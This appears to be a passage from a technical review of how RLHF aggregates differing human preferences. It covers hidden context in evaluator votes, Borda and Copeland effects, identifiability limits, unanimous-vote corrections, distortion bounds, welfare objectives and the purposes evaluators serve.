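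Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to evaluators. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some evaluators chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness votes scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness votes and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. Recording which question each evaluator answered would resolve the conflict, but collecting more votes of the same two kinds would not.

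Siththaranjan and colleagues' method learns a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness votes and 0.77 for the harmlessness votes, but only 0.53 for the combined data, which suggests that the method had detected the conflict between the two sets of votes. In one version, penalising responses with widely spread utilities reduced the share of prompts on which the model preferred harmful answers to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model. However, the method has to assume a form for the distributions, and they prove that comparisons with hidden context cannot always identify even the order of the average utilities.

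### The order depends on which alternatives people saw

Because Borda count averages over alternatives, the learned order can change with the choice of pairs, even with unlimited votes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people:

| Response | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average |
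|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that A and B are equally common in the data. If C makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, the fit ranks B first, but if C makes up 4 per cent, it ranks A first. Votes split almost evenly when people compare A and B directly, so their order depends on how well each does against C. A wins 57 per cent of the votes against C, and B wins 52 per cent.

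The ranking also depends on how noisy the choices are. When all three responses are equally common, A comes first. If everyone's choices become noisier, as if all the utilities were halved, B comes first, which agrees with the average. This is because smaller utility gaps lie on a straighter part of the link, where votes reflect the strength of preferences more accurately.

Merging votes before the fit changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting Bradley-Terry to majority labels leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat in a majority vote. This holds when each panel is large enough to reproduce the population's majority. With one vote per pair, there is nothing to merge and the rule is still Borda. In the example with A, B and C equally common, B beats both of the others, so Copeland ranks it first. But B's lead over A is so narrow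 that the fit to majority labels ranks A first until there are about a thousand votes per pair.

Shirali and colleagues looked for similar effects in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated the utilities of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party, and calculated the Borda counts that these utilities imply. When all four answers were equally common as alternatives, the third answer had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

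The Borda order was stable for about four in five of 1,519 survey questions. In the other 306, a different choice of alternatives could change the order, including the top answer in 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough. These figures come from fitted utilities, since the respondents never compared pairs of answers. An answer about someone's own next car is also very different from a judgement about what a chatbot should say to everyone.

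Sometimes no single utility can describe the votes. Suppose that one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this pattern of vote shares as an example. Each share implies a utility gap of ln 2, or 0.69, but the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to zero. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fit gives all three responses the same utility. Extra votes make it more certain that the cycle exists, but they don't remove it.

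### Who gave which answers

When every vote on a pair comes from a new, randomly chosen person, the number of votes for A has the same binomial distribution as if everyone had the same probability of choosing A. In the three-group example, the votes have the same distribution as in a population where everyone has a gap of −0.06. We therefore can't tell the two populations apart at any value of M, even though A has the higher average utility in one and the lower in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that if votes are anonymous, no method can always learn the order of average utilities, even for two items and two types of people.

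Linking two answers from the same person distinguishes the three-group population from the one where everyone has a gap of −0.06. In the three-group population, two different people both choose A 23.6 per cent of the time. One person judging the pair twice, with independent noise, chooses A both times 36.5 per cent of the time, because someone who chose A once probably belongs to the group that strongly prefers it. The difference, 0.129, is the variance of people's individual win probabilities. In the population where everyone has the same gap, both figures would be 23.6 per cent.

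Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the fit. A second-order expansion of the link gives

pooled win probability ≈ F(average gap) + ½ × F″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

and they estimate the variance of the gaps by dividing the variance of the win probabilities by the squared slope of the link. Nobody has to answer the same question twice. The method trains a model on pairs of answers that the same people gave to different questions, and this model predicts how often one person would choose A both times.

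The correction was tested in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of people. Standard DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the policy with the best average utility favoured two groups of responses on either side. The corrected version moved towards the better policy, and moved further when the correction was stronger than the theory recommends. The expansion is less reliable when people differ greatly. For the three-group pair, the corrected equation has both negative and positive solutions, including −0.12 and +1.78, so it does not determine which item has the higher average utility.

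Asking each person more times helps, but it cannot determine the average gap exactly. If each person answers k times about one pair, the data determine the averages of the first k powers of the individual win probabilities. Populations with different average gaps can still produce the same distribution of answers, for the same reason that no fixed number of votes gives an unbiased estimate of the gap.

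Assumptions about the structure of utilities can supply the missing information. Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Even then, one comparison per person cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between opposing preferences, but two are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the whole distribution of weights. The survey also mentions that asking people to pick the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to answer, can provide information about how strongly they feel.

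A project therefore has to choose how many answers to collect from each person, as well as N and M. With the same pairs and the same M, it could collect 10,000 judgements from 10,000 people or from 1,000 people who each judge ten pairs. Only the second design would show how one person's answers to different questions are related, and only if the project records who gave each answer.

### Using only unanimous votes

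A project that knows the groups in advance can ask one person from each group about every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that, under Bradley-Terry, unanimous results then reveal the average gap. The odds that one person chooses A are e^(own gap), so with one person from each group,

probability that all choose A / probability that all choose B = e^(sum of the gaps)

In the three-group example, the three representatives all choose A 5.32 per cent of the time and all choose B 0.40 per cent of the time. The ratio is 13.5, its logarithm is 2.6, and a third of that is 0.87, the correct average gap. The method depends on knowing that each vote represents a different group. Three people drawn at random from the whole population would be unanimous more often, but 54 per cent of their unanimous votes would favour B.

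However, the three representatives agree only 5.7 per cent of the time in this example, so it takes about 52 votes to get one usable result. Shirali and colleagues looked for a training loss that also uses the votes from cases where the representatives disagree. They proved that with more than three types of people, any loss that trains the policy directly and always converges to the policy with the best average utility must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the votes but requires more training and storage.

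Shirali and colleagues simulated votes from three types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Reward models trained on anonymous single votes agreed with the average utility on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, while those trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9 per cent. For policies trained with DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But the simulation kept drawing votes on each pair until the three types agreed, so training on unanimous votes required several times as many votes. The experiment does not show whether it would also do better with the same number of votes.

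### How much average utility can a method lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly a method can do when it has unlimited votes but people have different utilities. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people vote according to Bradley-Terry, with every utility gap multiplied by a number b. The larger b is, the less random the votes are. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

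If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b)

when there are many items. The proof imagines a small minority who give one special item a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority give the special item 0 and everything else a small positive utility. With the right group sizes, every pair splits the votes evenly. The votes then contain no clue about which item is special, although its average utility is much higher than that of the others.

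If nothing limits how far the policy may move from the original model, standard RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of this expression.

| b | Vote share at the largest possible gap | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues consider b = 4.6 plausible and call a distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. Noisy choices again limit the loss, though a project would need more votes to measure the win probabilities. For large b, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about b, which is twice the lowest possible value.

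A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee without fitting a utility. It searches for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half of the votes against those of any other policy, and it randomises between responses when the votes form a cycle.

The gap between the methods widens when the policy has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with b. In an example that Gölz and colleagues construct, most votes compare one of two rare responses with a common third one, so the fit captures the difference between the two rare responses poorly. The original model rarely produces the third response, so the policy is left with the other two and produces the worse one. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. It is still unknown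 how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the original model itself, as is common.

Collecting several comparisons from each person does not improve the lower bound for methods that ignore who made each comparison. For two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for methods that rarely select an item that loses the majority vote against every other item. Borda and the Nash method both have this property. A method that used the links between a person's answers might do better.

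### Is average utility the right target?

In these results, error means the fit's departure from average utility. An average only makes sense if one unit of utility means the same for everyone, which votes alone cannot establish. Under Bradley-Terry, the noise in a person's choices sets the unit. The first group in the three-group example may have a gap of 5 because its members care a great deal, or because they judge more carefully than the others. If all three groups care equally strongly, B is better for two thirds of the population and should have the higher average. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1.

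Shirali and colleagues defend the average with a theorem. Comparisons reveal each person's utilities only up to an added constant. Under weak conditions, weighted sums are the only ways of combining utilities that rank the options the same way whatever these constants are. The theorem rules out maximising the utility of the worst-off person, for example, because comparisons do not show who is worst off. Among weighted sums, they regard equal weights as the natural choice. However, they accept that the choice is social and political, that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and that it may sometimes be better to define the goal by people's choices without assuming that utilities exist.

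Halpern and colleagues discuss objectives that depend on how utility is distributed across people. If one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1, the averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first. Such an objective needs a meaningful zero point and a comparable unit, so it requires more than comparisons.

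Borda and majority rule also have advantages. Majority rule gives each person the same influence, however strongly they feel. Borda favours widely acceptable responses over those that some people love and others hate, though its critics object that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving little weight to extreme preferences harms the low-income students in their example, but that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that Borda gives evaluators a reason to misreport their preferences, since ranking a strong rival last helps their favourite.

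A further objection is that a prompt may not have a single best response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each of 107 prompts, three people from a group of 20 Malaysians marked three responses as acceptable or not. On 79 per cent of the prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two people. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner discards the other acceptable responses.

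That percentage is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If each decision were an independent draw with that probability, about 80 per cent of the prompts would meet the same standard. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable, which a forced choice between two responses cannot record.

### What the extra evaluators are for

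The right target depends on why a project asks people for judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for evaluators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The table shows how each role bears on the number of evaluators.

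| Purpose | Whom to ask | What more evaluators add | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Fewer mistakes in applying the designers' standard | Majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Stronger evidence, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes | Majority is usually enough |
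| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | A more precise estimate of how opinion divides | Vote share |
| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | A group with a better claim to speak for the public | Majority rule is a common default, but needs a moral justification |

Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project mainly in the first row. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened evaluators by how often their judgements matched the researchers' own. For that purpose, an evaluator who wants something different is wrong, and a larger panel helps to outvote that evaluator. If the purpose is to learn what the public thinks, the same screening removes people whose views should be counted. High agreement between evaluators is then no longer a sign of quality, and weighting people by how often they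 agree with the majority would suppress minority views.

Projects often leave the evaluators' role unclear. Coyne points out that evaluators instructed to choose "helpful" or "harmless" responses may not know whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or community standards. If they interpret the instruction differently, their votes contain another form of hidden context. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and assigning evaluators a suitable role for each. For example, a few experts could judge whether a response is medically accurate, and a representative sample could judge whether its tone is offensive.

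The purpose also determines whether a project needs many people to judge the same pair or only many people overall. If the project assigns a representative sample of people to pairs at random, one vote per pair is enough for a pooled fit to learn from the whole population. But a decision about a single pair needs many people on that pair, because a few people may not include anyone from a minority. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population, five randomly chosen people will include none of its members 59 per cent of the time, while 30 people will include none 4 per cent of the time.
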